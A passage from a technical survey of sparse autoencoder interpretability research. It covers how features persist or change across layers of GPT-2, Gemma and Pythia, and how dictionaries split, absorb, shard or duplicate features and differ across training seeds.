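A feature without a successor may have left the residual stream, or the next layer's dictionary may have failed to learn it. If the dictionary failed to learn it, the feature's direction should appear in that layer's reconstruction error. Balcells and colleagues measured how much of the next layer's error lay along each disappearing feature's old decoder vector, using tokens on which the feature had fired. They found no sign of the missing features in the error and concluded that they probably no longer exist downstream, possibly because they split or merged.

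The test covers only the error, so it would miss a direction that the next dictionary reproduces with different features, as happens when a feature splits. Suppose a rare feature is either on or off, and the next dictionary replaces it with two features that each cover half of its tokens. Each half then correlates with the original at about 0.71, well below the 0.95 threshold, so the original counts as disappeared and both halves count as new, although no information has been lost. Even a single successor that fires on nine tenths of the same tokens would fall just below the threshold.

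Some groups contain changes of this type. A layer-2 feature responds to "evidence" in court cases, economics and scientific data, while a layer-4 feature in the same group responds only to evidence in court. Another group starts at layer 5 with a feature for "special" in several contexts and includes a layer-7 feature for "Special" in the title of a law enforcement official. Some of the turnover in features comes from the dictionaries dividing similar content differently, so the share of features that appear or disappear is a rough upper bound on how much meaning the stream gains and loses between layers.

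### AND-like and OR-like cases

Necessity and sufficiency can also reveal a downstream feature that combines two upstream ones. If two upstream features each have a necessity of 0.99 for the same target, both must be on at least 98% of the time that the target is on, which resembles an AND gate. If each has a sufficiency near 1, the target is nearly always on when either one is, as in an OR gate. Balcells and colleagues looked for targets with exactly two such neighbours at 0.999 or higher.

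In one AND-like case, a layer-2 feature for mentions of Estonia has two layer-1 neighbours, a feature for the Baltic region and a feature for place names, especially Estonian ones. In a second case, a feature for references to sheep and a feature for the word "Lamb" precede a feature for lamb.

In one OR-like case, two layer-0 features both lead to a layer-1 feature for the term "Life". One responds to "Life" in the names of organisations, and the other responds to it in "MetLife Stadium" and "Half-Life". A layer-0 feature can respond only to the embedding, so neither can pick out organisations or stadiums. GPT-2 uses different tokens for a word with and without a space before it. The two features probably respond to the two tokens for "Life", which the layer-1 feature would then merge.

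The resemblance to logic gates is loose. High necessity means the target rarely fires unless both neighbours are on, but it could still be off when both are on. High sufficiency doesn't rule out the target firing when both neighbours are off. The neighbours in these examples also overlap in meaning. Someone listing the causes of the Estonia feature would find Estonia and the Baltic region, and might mistake what is mostly one idea, described at two levels of precision, for a combination of two ideas.

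### Checking the matches by ablation

Since none of the four measures is causal, Balcells and colleagues tested a sample of feature pairs. They divided each measure's scale into ten bins and drew ten feature pairs per bin for every two neighbouring layers. For each pair, they set the upstream feature to zero and added back the stored reconstruction error, so that the dictionary's inaccuracy would not affect the result. They then ran the next layer and recorded the change in the downstream feature.

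The average effect rose with similarity on all four measures, most weakly for Jaccard. Balcells and colleagues treat the measures as weak indicators of causal effect and describe their graph as primarily correlational. Removing one feature at a time can also miss redundant "sibling" causes, as they acknowledge, so the test is least reliable where redundancy is greatest.

### One dictionary for every layer

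When each layer has its own dictionary, features have to be matched across dictionaries before anyone can say that one persists, and the result depends on the matching. Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024), in *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, avoided this step by training a single dictionary on the residual stream at all layers. They treated the vector from each layer as a separate training example, so each feature has the same encoder and decoder vectors at every layer, and its activation at layer 2 can be compared directly with its activation at layer 8. Most of their experiments used Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. In the main experiments, the dictionary had 64 times as many features as the stream has dimensions, and TopK kept 32 features active for each vector.

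Lawson and colleagues expected a feature to switch on when a block writes its direction and then stay on, as it would if the stream simply carried information forward. Over 10 million tokens, most features were active at several layers. On an individual prompt, however, most activity was confined to a single layer, and the layer at which a feature fired varied from token to token.

To measure the difference, they treated each feature's activity as a distribution over layers and calculated its variance. A feature that is active only at layer 2 on one token and only at layer 8 on another has a variance of zero on each token but a variance of 9 when the two are pooled. A feature that is equally active from layer 2 to layer 8 on every token has a variance of 4 whether the tokens are pooled or not. Lawson and colleagues computed two ratios:

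$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[\text{Var}(L \mid J)]}{\text{Var}(L)} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{\mathbb{E}[\text{Var}(L \mid J, T)]}{\mathbb{E}[\text{Var}(L \mid J)]}$$

Here $L$ is the layer, $J$ the feature and $T$ the token. The left-hand ratio is the spread of a typical feature over the whole corpus relative to the spread of all features together, and was between 54% and 88%. The right-hand ratio is a feature's spread on a single token relative to its spread over the corpus, and was only about 1% to 10%.

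A feature can fire at several consecutive layers on each token and still have a low value on the right. In a model with 24 layers, a feature that is equally likely to be active at any layer has a variance of about 48. If it stays on for five consecutive layers on each token, its variance per token is 2, or about 4% of 48. The ratio therefore rules out features that typically stay on through most of a deep model, but not features that stay on for a few layers. The evidence for activity at a single layer comes from the charts of individual prompts.

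So a feature that is active at ten layers in a corpus-wide chart may not have ten active copies on a given input. Double counting arises only when several copies are active on the token being studied. The panic features meet this condition, because a correlation of 0.97 or more means they fire on the same tokens at neighbouring layers.

A shared dictionary can also make a feature seem to persist through fewer layers than it does. The feature's direction may turn away from the one encoder vector that detects it, whereas separate dictionaries learn their own encoder vectors and can follow the direction as it turns. Studies of crosscoders have found such drift too. The limit of 32 active features could have a similar effect, because later blocks keep adding to the stream. A direction that stays the same size then makes up a smaller part of the total and may drop out of the top 32 while still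 present.

Lawson and colleagues tested whether a change of coordinates between layers caused the drift. Before passing the vectors to the dictionary, they applied a "tuned lens", a learned linear map for each layer that translates its stream into the final layer's coordinates. Activity on single tokens became somewhat more spread out, but the corpus-wide ratio fell to around 40%, and the overall pattern stayed much the same.

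They also checked whether the shared dictionary had learned separate copies of the same feature for different layers. They compared the real dictionaries with an artificial one made of noisy copies of random vectors. The real dictionaries had few pairs of features as similar as those copies, so near-duplicates do not seem to explain why activity is so brief. This check would have missed a copy whose direction had changed substantially.

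The charts for GPT-2 small, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B looked similar to those for Pythia. The Gemma result deserves less weight, however, because the dictionary's reconstruction was worse. It left 21% of the variance unexplained, and running the model on it raised the prediction loss by 1.48, compared with 0.40 to 0.57 for the Pythia models.

### Where features come from in Gemma 2 2B

A match between adjacent layers does not show whether the block outputs in between contained the same direction. To find out, Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues (2025), in *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models*, compared state and write dictionaries. For Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 layers, they used existing dictionaries of about 16,000 features for the residual stream and the MLP outputs, and trained their own for the attention outputs.

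They start from a feature in the stream at the end of a layer and look for its most similar counterpart in each of three other dictionaries: the stream at the end of the previous layer, the attention output, and the MLP output. If $d_t$ is the target's decoder vector, the score for dictionary $P$ is

$$s^{(P)} = \max_k\; d_t \cdot d_k^{(P)}$$

which is the highest cosine similarity, since all the decoder vectors have length one. The scores suggest four patterns of origin:

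| Match in the previous stream | Match in the MLP or attention output | Likely origin |
|---|---|---|
| High | Low | Carried over from the previous layer |
| High | High | Carried over and processed by a block |
| Low | High | New at this layer |
| Low | Low | Not explained by similarity |

The cut-offs for "high" and "low" differ from layer to layer. A feature with a match only in the previous stream is consistent with passive carrying. A feature that also has a match in a block's output is consistent with reinforcement, because the block can write a direction that the stream already contained.

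Joining such matches into a chain, which Laptev and colleagues call a flow graph, shows how a feature is built up gradually. One of their graphs ends in a layer-24 feature for particle physics. It starts at around layer 7 with features related to experiments and measurements, then moves towards gauge theories and symmetries. The subject remains particle physics, but the layer-7 and layer-24 features would be poor substitutes for each other.

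Similar decoder vectors show only what a block can write, so Laptev and colleagues also recorded which matches were active on samples of web pages, children's stories, mathematical writing and Python code. They sorted each active feature by which of its three matches were active on the same token. The largest group had no active match, which the researchers suggest may be due to sporadic activations or matching errors.

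In layers 0 to 5, most features had either no active match or one only in the previous stream. The proportions were fairly stable from layer 6 to layer 15. From layer 16, the share with a match only in the previous stream grew, and after layer 18 the share with a match only in the MLP output shrank. Laptev and colleagues take this to mean that later layers form fewer new features. Dictionaries for a 32-layer Llama model showed a similar three-part pattern, with the same late rise in inherited features. Attention matches were much more common in the Llama model, and Laptev and colleagues suspect that their own attention dictionaries for Gemma were not trained well enough.

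A feature's origin could also vary from token to token. Among features whose only active match on some token was in the previous stream, 72% had no active match on another token, and 33% had active matches in both the previous stream and the MLP output on another token. The same meaning can evidently be carried forward on one input and reinforced on another, so assigning each feature a single origin would be a mistake.

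### Removing one predecessor or all of them

To test whether matched predecessors cause later features to activate, Laptev and colleagues removed the predecessors. For each of about 13,000 active target features from layers 6, 12 and 18, they subtracted the matched predecessor's contribution (its activation times its decoder vector) from the model's activations at that token and checked whether the target switched off. They also measured the fractional drop in the target's activation, which is 1 when the target switches off completely.

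Choosing the most similar predecessor worked much better than choosing at random from the five most similar, so the degree of similarity helps identify causes. Predecessors in the residual stream had the most influence. Removing a target's only active predecessor had a larger effect than removing one of several.

Laptev and colleagues plot the success rates without giving figures, but they report that in most cases the target switched off only when they removed all of its active predecessors. Redundancy would produce this result. If the copy in the stream contributes 2.0 to a target with a threshold of 1.5, and an MLP block independently writes the same direction and contributes 1.8, then either is enough alone. Removing one at a time leaves the target on and makes each look dispensable, although together they account for all of its activation.

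However, the two sources are not always independent. When a target had active matches in both the stream and a block's output, removing the stream match often switched off either the block's match or the target entirely, with nearly equal frequency. When the block's match switched off, the block was probably reading the direction from the stream before writing more of it. This is the most direct evidence of reinforcement in these studies.

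Removing every matched predecessor did not always switch the target off either; in many cases it was about as likely to stay active. Some of its causes must therefore lie outside the three best matches, so decoder similarity is a useful but incomplete guide to where a feature came from. The other causes might be less similar features, or information that attention brings from other positions, where Laptev and colleagues did not intervene.

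### How much depends on the threshold

The figures for GPT-2 small depend on a correlation threshold of 0.95 that Balcells and colleagues chose by hand. Starting with pairs that correlated at around 0.5, an experimenter read the two machine-written labels for each pair, judged whether they meant the same thing, and moved the threshold up or down until the range was narrow. The labels were often wrong. For example, a pair with a correlation of 0.99 had one label about padding or cushioning and another about objects with flat surfaces, but the upstream feature responded to the words "pad" and "pads". Mistakes like this probably pushed the threshold up, because a wrong label can easily make two equivalent features look different but rarely makes two unrelated features look the same.

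Meaning does not change abruptly at the 0.95 threshold. The features in one pair at 0.98 are labelled as people's names in general and the name "Don", while those in a pair at 0.82 are labelled as long number sequences and phone numbers. A lower threshold would count more features as passed through, but it would also join features that should stay separate. When Balcells and colleagues built a graph with a threshold of 0.1, one group covered both "allen" and "adams".

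The choice of criterion may also explain why the two studies disagree about depth. Balcells and colleagues found that matches became rarer in the later layers of GPT-2 small, whereas Laptev and colleagues found that inherited features became more common in the later layers of Gemma 2 2B. Balcells and colleagues counted each dictionary entry once and required a very high correlation. Laptev and colleagues counted a feature each time it was active in the sample, which gave common features more weight, and required only that the most similar predecessor also be active. Differences between the models may also contribute. Lawson and colleagues found that in larger Pythia models, neighbouring states were more alike and features tended to be spread over more layers. None of these studies applied the same criterion to both GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B, so the disagreement remains unresolved.

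There is good evidence that features repeat across layers. In GPT-2 small, a minority of features have a near copy in the next layer even by a strict standard, and some have one at layer after layer. In Gemma 2 2B, removing a feature often weakens or switches off the similar feature in the next layer. It is much less certain how common repetition is, because a strict correlation threshold misses features that have split, while a loose one matches features with different meanings. None of these experiments measures what share of the repetition is passive. To determine this for a single target, a researcher would have to check which copies are active on that input and which blocks wrote them.

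## Several features with one meaning in the same dictionary

Taking contributors from one complete cut avoids counting the same direction once per layer, but the list can still contain redundant features, because a single dictionary often has several features for much the same thing. A general feature can split into specific ones, or a specific feature can absorb part of a general one. Two features can also have nearly the same decoder vector, and if they fire in different contexts, the dictionary has split one direction between them.

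### Splitting

In splitting, several specific features replace one general feature, usually when researchers train a larger dictionary on the same activations. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) gives an example from Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's collection of dictionaries for its Gemma 2 models. One layer-0 dictionary has a feature for tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and another for tokens that start with an uppercase "L", and both are needed to identify the letter reliably.

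Training favours several features with a shared meaning because they can reduce the number of active features per token. Suppose the stream contains a direction $g$ for the letter plus either $u$ for uppercase or $v$ for lowercase, all perpendicular and of length one. A dictionary with separate features for $g$, $u$ and $v$ reproduces every such token exactly, but two features are active each time. A dictionary with one feature along $g+u$ and another along $g+v$ is just as accurate, with two features instead of three and only one active per token. A single feature for $g$ would be equally sparse, but the reconstruction would lose the case of the letter.

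Because both specific features contain $g$, their decoder vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.5. If the letter direction were twice as strong as the case direction, the similarity would be 0.8. A target that reads $g$ receives a contribution from whichever feature fires. Only one of them contributes on a single token, but a list of contributors that covers many inputs, or several positions in one text, will contain both.

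Chanin and colleagues detect splits by training a simple classifier on a feature's activations and then giving it a second feature. They count a split if the classifier's F1 score (a combined measure of false alarms and misses, from 0 to 1) rises by more than 0.03. Splits were more common in sparser dictionaries. They don't consider splits necessarily a problem, since both halves are easy to find and a researcher may prefer either level of detail.

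### Absorption

Absorption leaves the general feature in the dictionary, but the feature stops firing on some of the tokens it should cover. A more specific feature fires there instead and adds the general feature's direction along with its own. In a layer-3 dictionary for Gemma 2 2B, Chanin and colleagues found a feature that seems to detect words starting with S but doesn't fire on "short", where a feature for that word fires instead.

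They checked that the "short" feature supplied the missing information. They took a direction for "starts with S" from a linear classifier for the first letter. The "short" feature's decoder vector had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with that direction, about a fifth of the general feature's. But it fired about five times as strongly, so it added about as much of the S direction to the stream as the general feature would. Ablating it damaged the model's ability to name the first letter far more than ablating any other feature. After they removed the S direction from the feature, ablating it no longer had a significant effect.

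The sparsity penalty explains this behaviour. Let $s$ be the direction for "starts with S" and $w$ the direction for the word "short", again perpendicular and of length one. Separate features reproduce $s+w$ with two activations of 1, for an L1 penalty of 2. A single feature along $s+w$ reproduces it exactly with one activation of $\sqrt{2}$, for a penalty of about 1.41. Using the single feature doesn't reduce accuracy, because "short" always starts with S.

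Chanin and colleagues confirmed this with a toy model that had four perpendicular features. When the features fired independently, an SAE with four entries recovered them perfectly. When one feature could fire only alongside another, the SAE learned the absorbed version. They proved that absorption lowers the loss in this setting. They also found absorption in every language-model dictionary they tested, with more of it in wider and sparser ones.

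Absorption hides the general cause in a list of contributors. If a target reads the S direction, its contributor on this token is labelled "short", so a reader would reasonably think that the word's meaning mattered.

### Near-duplicates and sharding

Two features are near-duplicates if their decoder vectors point in almost the same direction, whatever the cause. Splitting produces near-duplicates when the shared component is large. Absorption can also produce them. In the worked example, the decoder vector along $s+w$ has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with $s$.

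Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, treat near-duplicate features as a failure of the dictionary. They argue that a good dictionary should consist of "atomic interpretable units", with features and concepts matched one to one. They count two features as redundant when their decoder vectors have a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Decoder similarity is only a rough guide to meaning, since its rank correlation with the similarity of the features' machine-written explanations was a moderate 0.42.

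The training objective doesn't directly penalize similar decoder vectors. Zhang and Wang argue that it does discourage similar encoder vectors, because two features that detect the same thing would fire together, and merging them would preserve the reconstruction with one fewer active feature. This argument holds for a penalty on the number of active features, but an L1 penalty discourages duplicates less. Exact duplicates can fire together without increasing the L1 penalty, since two with activations of 1 add as much to it as one feature with an activation of 2. Each duplicate would then appear separately among a target's contributors.

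In sharding, features have similar decoder vectors but dissimilar encoder vectors, and they fire in different contexts. Zhang and Wang imagine a dictionary with several features for colour, each also depending on something irrelevant, such as gendered language or the position of a word in the sentence. Whenever colour matters, one of these features fires.

Splitting one direction between two shards changes neither the reconstruction nor the number of active features, so those parts of the objective do not penalise it. Zhang and Wang suggest that penalties on dead features (entries that never fire) may encourage sharding, because entries that would otherwise be dead can fire as shards. Sharding may also help with detection. Each feature has only one encoder vector and one threshold, which may not be enough to detect a concept in every context without false activations, whereas two shards can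 use different vectors and thresholds.

The main example is a pair of features from a TopK dictionary with about 65,000 features for Pythia-160M. One fires on "the" and the other on possessives such as "whose". The cosine similarity is 0.74 between their decoder vectors and 0.21 between their encoder vectors. In the sample, the first feature fired 316 times and the second 57 times, but they fired together only 7 times.

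Zhang and Wang tested whether later layers respond to the two features in the same way by adding equal amounts of each decoder direction to the residual stream at positions where neither feature was active. They used 18 prompts and measured the score for " aim" as the next token. One direction raised the score by 0.556 on average, with increases on 15 prompts, and the other raised it by 0.611, with increases on 16. The full patterns of effects had a cosine similarity of 0.943, and the pair outperformed control pairs with dissimilar decoder vectors.

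Similar directions had similar effects in the running model, at least for this pair and this token. It is less clear whether the features have one meaning, because the experiment added each direction outside its usual context, and a grammarian might keep articles and possessives apart. Zhang and Wang also compared firing positions across many pairs with similar decoder vectors. In 21.5% of pairs, the two features fired in largely separate places, as sharding requires. In 15.3%, one feature's positions fell largely within the other's, which they consider compatible with absorption. But firing positions alone can't distinguish absorption from sharding, because in the toy model of absorption the general and specific features never fire together.

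### Duplicates among the most dominant features

Averages over a whole dictionary can hide duplication in the features that matter most, so Zhang and Wang rank features by *dominance*. On input $x$, the dominance of feature $i$ is its share of the total activation:

$$\rho_i(x) = \frac{|f_i(x)|}{\sum_j |f_j(x)|}$$

If three features are active on an input at 6, 3 and 1, their dominance is 60%, 30% and 10%. Zhang and Wang averaged each feature's dominance over inputs, then used that average to divide the features of more than 600 dictionaries, covering seven SAE designs, into quarters.

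In the median dictionary, features in the most dominant quarter had 1.64 times as many near-duplicates as the average active feature. This pattern held in 71.5% of dictionaries and did not depend on the similarity threshold. It was stronger among the top ten features. In standard ReLU dictionaries, 26.1% of them had a near-duplicate within the most dominant quarter. The figure was 40.3% for BatchTopK, a version of TopK that sets the number of active features per batch of tokens instead of per token.

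These figures describe a small part of each dictionary. Across the seven designs, between 0.2% and 3.8% of features in the most dominant quarter had a near-duplicate. Redundancy also seems to vary widely between dictionaries of the same design. The standard ReLU dictionaries averaged 4.7 redundant pairs within the top ten, but the two or three affected features in a typical dictionary could form at most three pairs, so a minority of dictionaries probably had many more. Small models had the highest rates. In one dictionary for a model that writes children's stories, 28.6% of the most dominant quarter had near-duplicates.

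The encoder vectors of redundant pairs had an average cosine similarity of 0.43 among dominant features, compared with 0.66 in the other three quarters. This is consistent with sharding, but Zhang and Wang point out that establishing that two features fire in different contexts requires activation data.

A dominant feature also does not necessarily contribute the most to a target, because contribution depends on the direction the target reads as well as on activation. The study shows that duplication is concentrated in the features with the largest activations, which is a reason to check for it, but does not show how often duplication affects the explanation of a particular target.

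### Stitching dictionaries together

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) argue that SAEs do not produce a canonical set of features, meaning one that is unique, complete and atomic (its members have no smaller parts). They doubt that merging duplicate features and counting the rest would tell researchers much, though it would be enough if dictionaries found the features that a model really uses.

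To test completeness, they trained eight dictionaries, with between 768 and 98,304 features, on the layer-8 residual stream of GPT-2 small. They then moved features from larger dictionaries into smaller ones, which they call stitching. If a transplanted feature lowers the reconstruction error, the smaller dictionary lacked some information. If the error rises, the smaller dictionary already represented that information and the stitched version represents it twice.

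For GPT-2, a decoder similarity of about 0.7 separated the two outcomes fairly well. When Leask and colleagues compared a dictionary of 768 features with one of 1,536, they found 657 features in the larger dictionary below this threshold, including one for "make sure" whose closest counterparts had a similarity of only about 0.3. Adding all of these to the smaller dictionary reduced its error by almost 10%. Features above the threshold could replace groups of similar features in the smaller dictionary, usually with fewer active at once.

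Larger dictionaries therefore contain both new information and finer versions of information already in smaller ones. The useful threshold for Gemma 2 2B was lower, about 0.4, so 0.7 isn't a natural boundary between features that are the same and features that are different.

### Taking features apart

Some features in the larger dictionaries resembled several features in a smaller one, which suggested that they were combinations of those features. Leask and colleagues give an example with three colours and three shapes. A dictionary with six features can represent a blue square by activating "blue" and "square", while one with nine can have a "blue square" feature and activate only that. The sparsity penalty favours the nine combinations even though they add no information.

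They looked for such combinations by training a *meta-SAE*, a sparse autoencoder trained on the decoder vectors of another. It described 49,152 decoder vectors from a GPT-2 small autoencoder using 2,304 meta-features, with about four active for each vector. A feature for Albert Einstein broke down into meta-features for scientists, famous people, space, Germany, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given only the descriptions of a feature's meta-features, GPT-4o-mini picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. The meta-features also resembled the features of an ordinary dictionary of similar size.

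This is good evidence that many features have interpretable parts. Two contributors with different labels, such as Einstein and another German physicist, could affect a target through the same component. But the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder vectors, so Einstein's direction may contain something specific to Einstein that the parts leave out. The meta-SAE is also a sparse dictionary whose size researchers chose, so we have no more reason to call its parts atomic than to call the original features atomic.

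### The same training with a different seed

Uniqueness is easier to test, because researchers can train the same dictionary twice. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) kept the model, the data and its order fixed and changed only the random seed, which sets the SAE's initial weights. They paired the features of the two dictionaries one to one to maximize average similarity, once by encoder vector and once by decoder vector. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

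Dictionaries of 131,000 features for an MLP in Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of their features. Dictionaries of about 33,000 features for an MLP in Pythia 160M shared 42%. Paulo and Belrose trained nine dictionaries for the Pythia MLP and found that about 35% of a dictionary's features appeared in none of the other eight.

Many of the unshared features were easy to interpret. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its explanation scored 0.865 out of 1. The feature matched to it in the other dictionary had a similarity of only 0.10 and seemed to respond to characters inside longer words. A second training run may therefore not find a feature even if its label is clear.

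The 30% figure depends heavily on the type of dictionary. Overlap fell as dictionaries grew and as more features were active at once, and rose with longer training. ReLU dictionaries with an L1 penalty overlapped much more than TopK ones. Leask and colleagues found that 94% of features had a match between GPT-2 dictionaries of the same size, but they used ReLU dictionaries that were mostly smaller, and they required features to match only on decoder vectors. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) reports a 93.3% match between seeds for a dictionary with just 15 features.

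In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK dictionaries, differing only in the seed, on the residual stream at layer 7 of GPT-2. Each dictionary had 16,384 features. They measured how often each feature had a match by decoder vector in the other dictionaries. About 52% of features were stable, reappearing in at least 95% of the other dictionaries, and about 10% were unstable, reappearing in 5% or fewer. Longer training reduced the unstable share, but it levelled off at around 8%.

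Removing stable features also damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The unstable features fired on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable features, and their explanations more often described fragments of words. An unstable feature can still be a top contributor to some rare target, but most of what a dictionary captures seems to reappear after retraining with a different seed.

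### Whether there are true units to find

Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up the activations, not a complete list of the features a model uses. The evidence supports this, but models may still have true units that training fails to find. In their toy model of absorption, Chanin and colleagues put four true features into the data, and the SAE still learned something else. Paulo and Belrose themselves attribute the disagreement between seeds to the loss function's many local minima, where training can settle.

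Gerasimov and colleagues built another example of true features that training doesn't recover. In their synthetic data, 80 features pointed in general directions and 20 lay in a single plane. Training recovered the 80 almost every time, but the 20 reappeared in only about a quarter of runs. Retraining preserved the plane but not the individual features in it, because many different sets of directions can describe the same plane.

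Gerasimov and colleagues think something similar happens in GPT-2. The unstable features of one dictionary occupied roughly the same region of the stream as those of another, even though the individual features didn't match. But the region's effective dimension was about 60% of the stream's 768 dimensions, so the overlap is weaker evidence than it would be for a plane. They do not claim that every unstable feature arises this way.

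Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) argue for true units in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They assume that every activation is an exact sum of at most $K$ directions from some underlying dictionary, that all combinations of $K$ features occur with freely varying strengths, and that the directions are distinct enough for the sum to determine which ones are present. Under these assumptions, they prove that no other dictionary can describe the activations exactly with fewer active features, and that any smaller dictionary needs at least $2K$ active features on some inputs.

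This theory and the "blue square" argument differ in what they assume about strengths. A single "blue square" feature can replace "blue" and "square" exactly only if their strengths are always in the same proportion, because the feature has one fixed direction. But an SAE only has to approximate the activations, so a combined feature may still be worthwhile when the proportions vary a little.

The theory predicts that larger dictionaries keep the common features of smaller ones and add rarer ones. Peng and colleagues tested this on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. About 70% of the directions in dictionaries of 4,096 features had a match in every larger dictionary, up to 131,072 features.

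They also predicted that a general feature lost through splitting should return once the dictionary is large enough to hold both it and its specific versions. In a dictionary of 2,048 features, the main feature for words starting with "a" fired on only 24% of words starting with "ab", compared with 95% in the largest dictionary. The dip disappeared when smaller dictionaries were allowed as many active features as the largest ones, so it may have been caused by an overly strict limit on active features.

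These results weaken the claim that features only become finer as dictionaries grow, but they don't establish that a transformer's residual stream has true units. The theorem depends on its assumptions, 30% of the directions did not persist even at a similarity threshold of 0.7, and Peng and colleagues leave the residual stream to future work. Stable features could also reflect a shared bias in dictionary training rather than the model's own units. When Gerasimov and colleagues replaced GPT-2 with a randomly initialised copy, most of the stable features vanished, which is evidence against dictionary training alone producing them. Automatic explanations of the features could still score well in that control.

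### Different dictionaries for different purposes

Leask and colleagues are unsure whether canonical units exist, and advise researchers to try several dictionary sizes and use the one that suits the task. In their tests, the size that best identified a known property, such as the sentiment of a review, varied between datasets. A small dictionary may be better for testing whether a target depends on the letter L, and a large one for testing whether capitalisation matters.

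Choosing one dictionary is a reasonable response to the lack of a unique one, but it makes the number of contributors depend on the researcher's choice. The claim "three features explain this target" is then about the model and the dictionary together. If a second dictionary gives seven features with the same combined effect, the two explanations may agree about the model and differ only in how finely they divide that effect. They disagree about the model if they attribute the effect to different information.

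Several groups have tried to reduce the part of this variation that comes from chance. *Aligned Training* (2026) fixes the dot product of each feature's encoder and decoder vectors at one, which made dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B more alike across seeds. The two vectors don't have to be parallel, so the encoder can still avoid responding to other features. For instance, the encoder vector $(0, 5/3)$ from the earlier example and the decoder vector $(0.8, 0.6)$ have a dot product of one. For the image model CLIP, *Beyond SAEs* (2026) uses a different sparse-coding method, whose dictionaries formed more consistent clusters of directions from run to run.

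Dictionaries whose features are more consistent across training runs can be less accurate. Gerasimov and colleagues found that ReLU dictionaries trained on GPT-2 had almost no unstable features but explained 83% of the variance, compared with 89% for TopK dictionaries with a similar number of active features. They avoided most of this loss by pooling features from several TopK runs, removing near-duplicates, and starting a new dictionary from the features that reappeared most often. After brief further training, the new dictionary explained nearly as much variance as a standard one.

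The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) recommends reporting stability across seeds alongside reconstruction error. That would show which contributors are likely to reappear after retraining, but it wouldn't detect redundancy or absorption that occurs in every run. If each dictionary has a "starts with S" feature that misses "short", the feature counts as stable, and the pooled "starts with S" features still miss "short".

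## When two contributors count as having the same meaning

The number of separate causes on a list of contributors depends on which features a researcher treats as the same, even when the model and dictionary are fixed. A feature has a trigger (the inputs that make it fire) and an effect (what changes once it fires), and most tests of sameness cover only one of these. Comparing firing patterns or encoder vectors tests whether two features share a trigger, and comparing labels or top examples usually does too. Comparing decoder vectors or downstream connections tests whether they share an effect. These tests often give different results because two features can have the same trigger but different effects, or the reverse.

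### Labels and top examples

The easiest test is to compare the two features' labels. The panic features show that copies of one feature can have different labels. Different features can also have the same label, because a label may leave out part of what activates a feature. Zhang and Wang imagine a rare feature that fires on mentions of Socrates and mentions of Los Angeles, about 0.01% of tokens in all. If a researcher checks the label "Socrates" on random text, the sample will probably contain neither trigger, so the feature will stay off as predicted and the label will get a perfect score. Another feature that fires only on mentions of Socrates could have the same label and score.

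Labels can also be wrong about how strongly a feature fires. Zhang and Wang compared correct labels for 80 synthetic features with labels that swapped the high and middling activations. Scoring methods that test only whether a feature fires gave the correct label a higher score for at most 22 of the 80. When a language model was asked to rank three examples by activation strength, the correct label scored higher every time.

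Comparing top examples directly avoids mistakes in the labels, but top examples show only where a feature is strongest. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) steered with features whose top examples were an AI system's disclaimers about itself. The generated text switched to a contemplative voice in a Qwen3 model and to a collective "we" in Gemma 2 2B. They conclude that the label described when the features fire, not what they cause.

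It is also easy to mistake the text that follows a feature's activation for what triggers the feature. Ameisen and colleagues at first thought a feature for adding numbers ending in 6 and 9 was for sums ending in 5, because of the text that came after it. Both kinds of feature activate next to fives, but 7 + 8 would activate only the one for sums.

Some of these errors disappear if the label is also based on the tokens a feature promotes. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025) reports that labels based on activating inputs fail to capture a feature's effect on the output, and that combining input and output evidence works best.

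### Firing on the same tokens

A researcher can skip labels altogether and measure how often two features fire together. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, define the co-activation of features $j$ and $k$ as

$$\rho_{jk} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[f_j f_k]}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[f_j^2]\;\mathbb{E}[f_k^2]}}$$

The cosine similarity between two features' activations across tokens is 1 if the activations are always proportional and 0 if the features never fire together. It uses the full range of activations, but features that fire together can still do different things. On the word "Dallas", for example, one feature might represent the city and another the state it is in.

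Like correlation between layers, co-activation misses features that have split. When the parts fire on separate tokens, each part's co-activation with the original is the square root of its share of the original's mean squared activation, so a part with a tenth share has a co-activation of only 0.32. The parts' co-activation with each other is 0. Shards, such as the features for "the" and for possessives, also rarely fire together.

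When two features partly overlap, it is hard to tell whether they have the same meaning. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (2026) arranges features into a hierarchy and compares siblings. In a dictionary for the image model CLIP, about 1,700 features had a Jaccard similarity above 0.5 with their closest sibling. The paper calls these features potentially redundant, but says that lower in the hierarchy it becomes harder to tell very similar features from redundant ones.

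Two features can also match more closely in one direction than in the other. Suvorikova and colleagues trained dictionaries with different seeds on a small model that writes children's stories. They gave each feature a weight equal to its share of the dictionary's total squared activation, then distributed that weight over the other dictionary's features, favouring those that fire on the same tokens. In stories about families, 98.75% of the weight of a feature with the top tokens "mom", "dad" and "my" went to a feature with the same top tokens. This made up only 54.76% of the second feature's weight, because that weight was about 1.8 times as large. The proportions also depended on the text. Of the 120 they tested, 91 showed a statistically significant difference between family stories and animal stories.

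### Comparing the vectors

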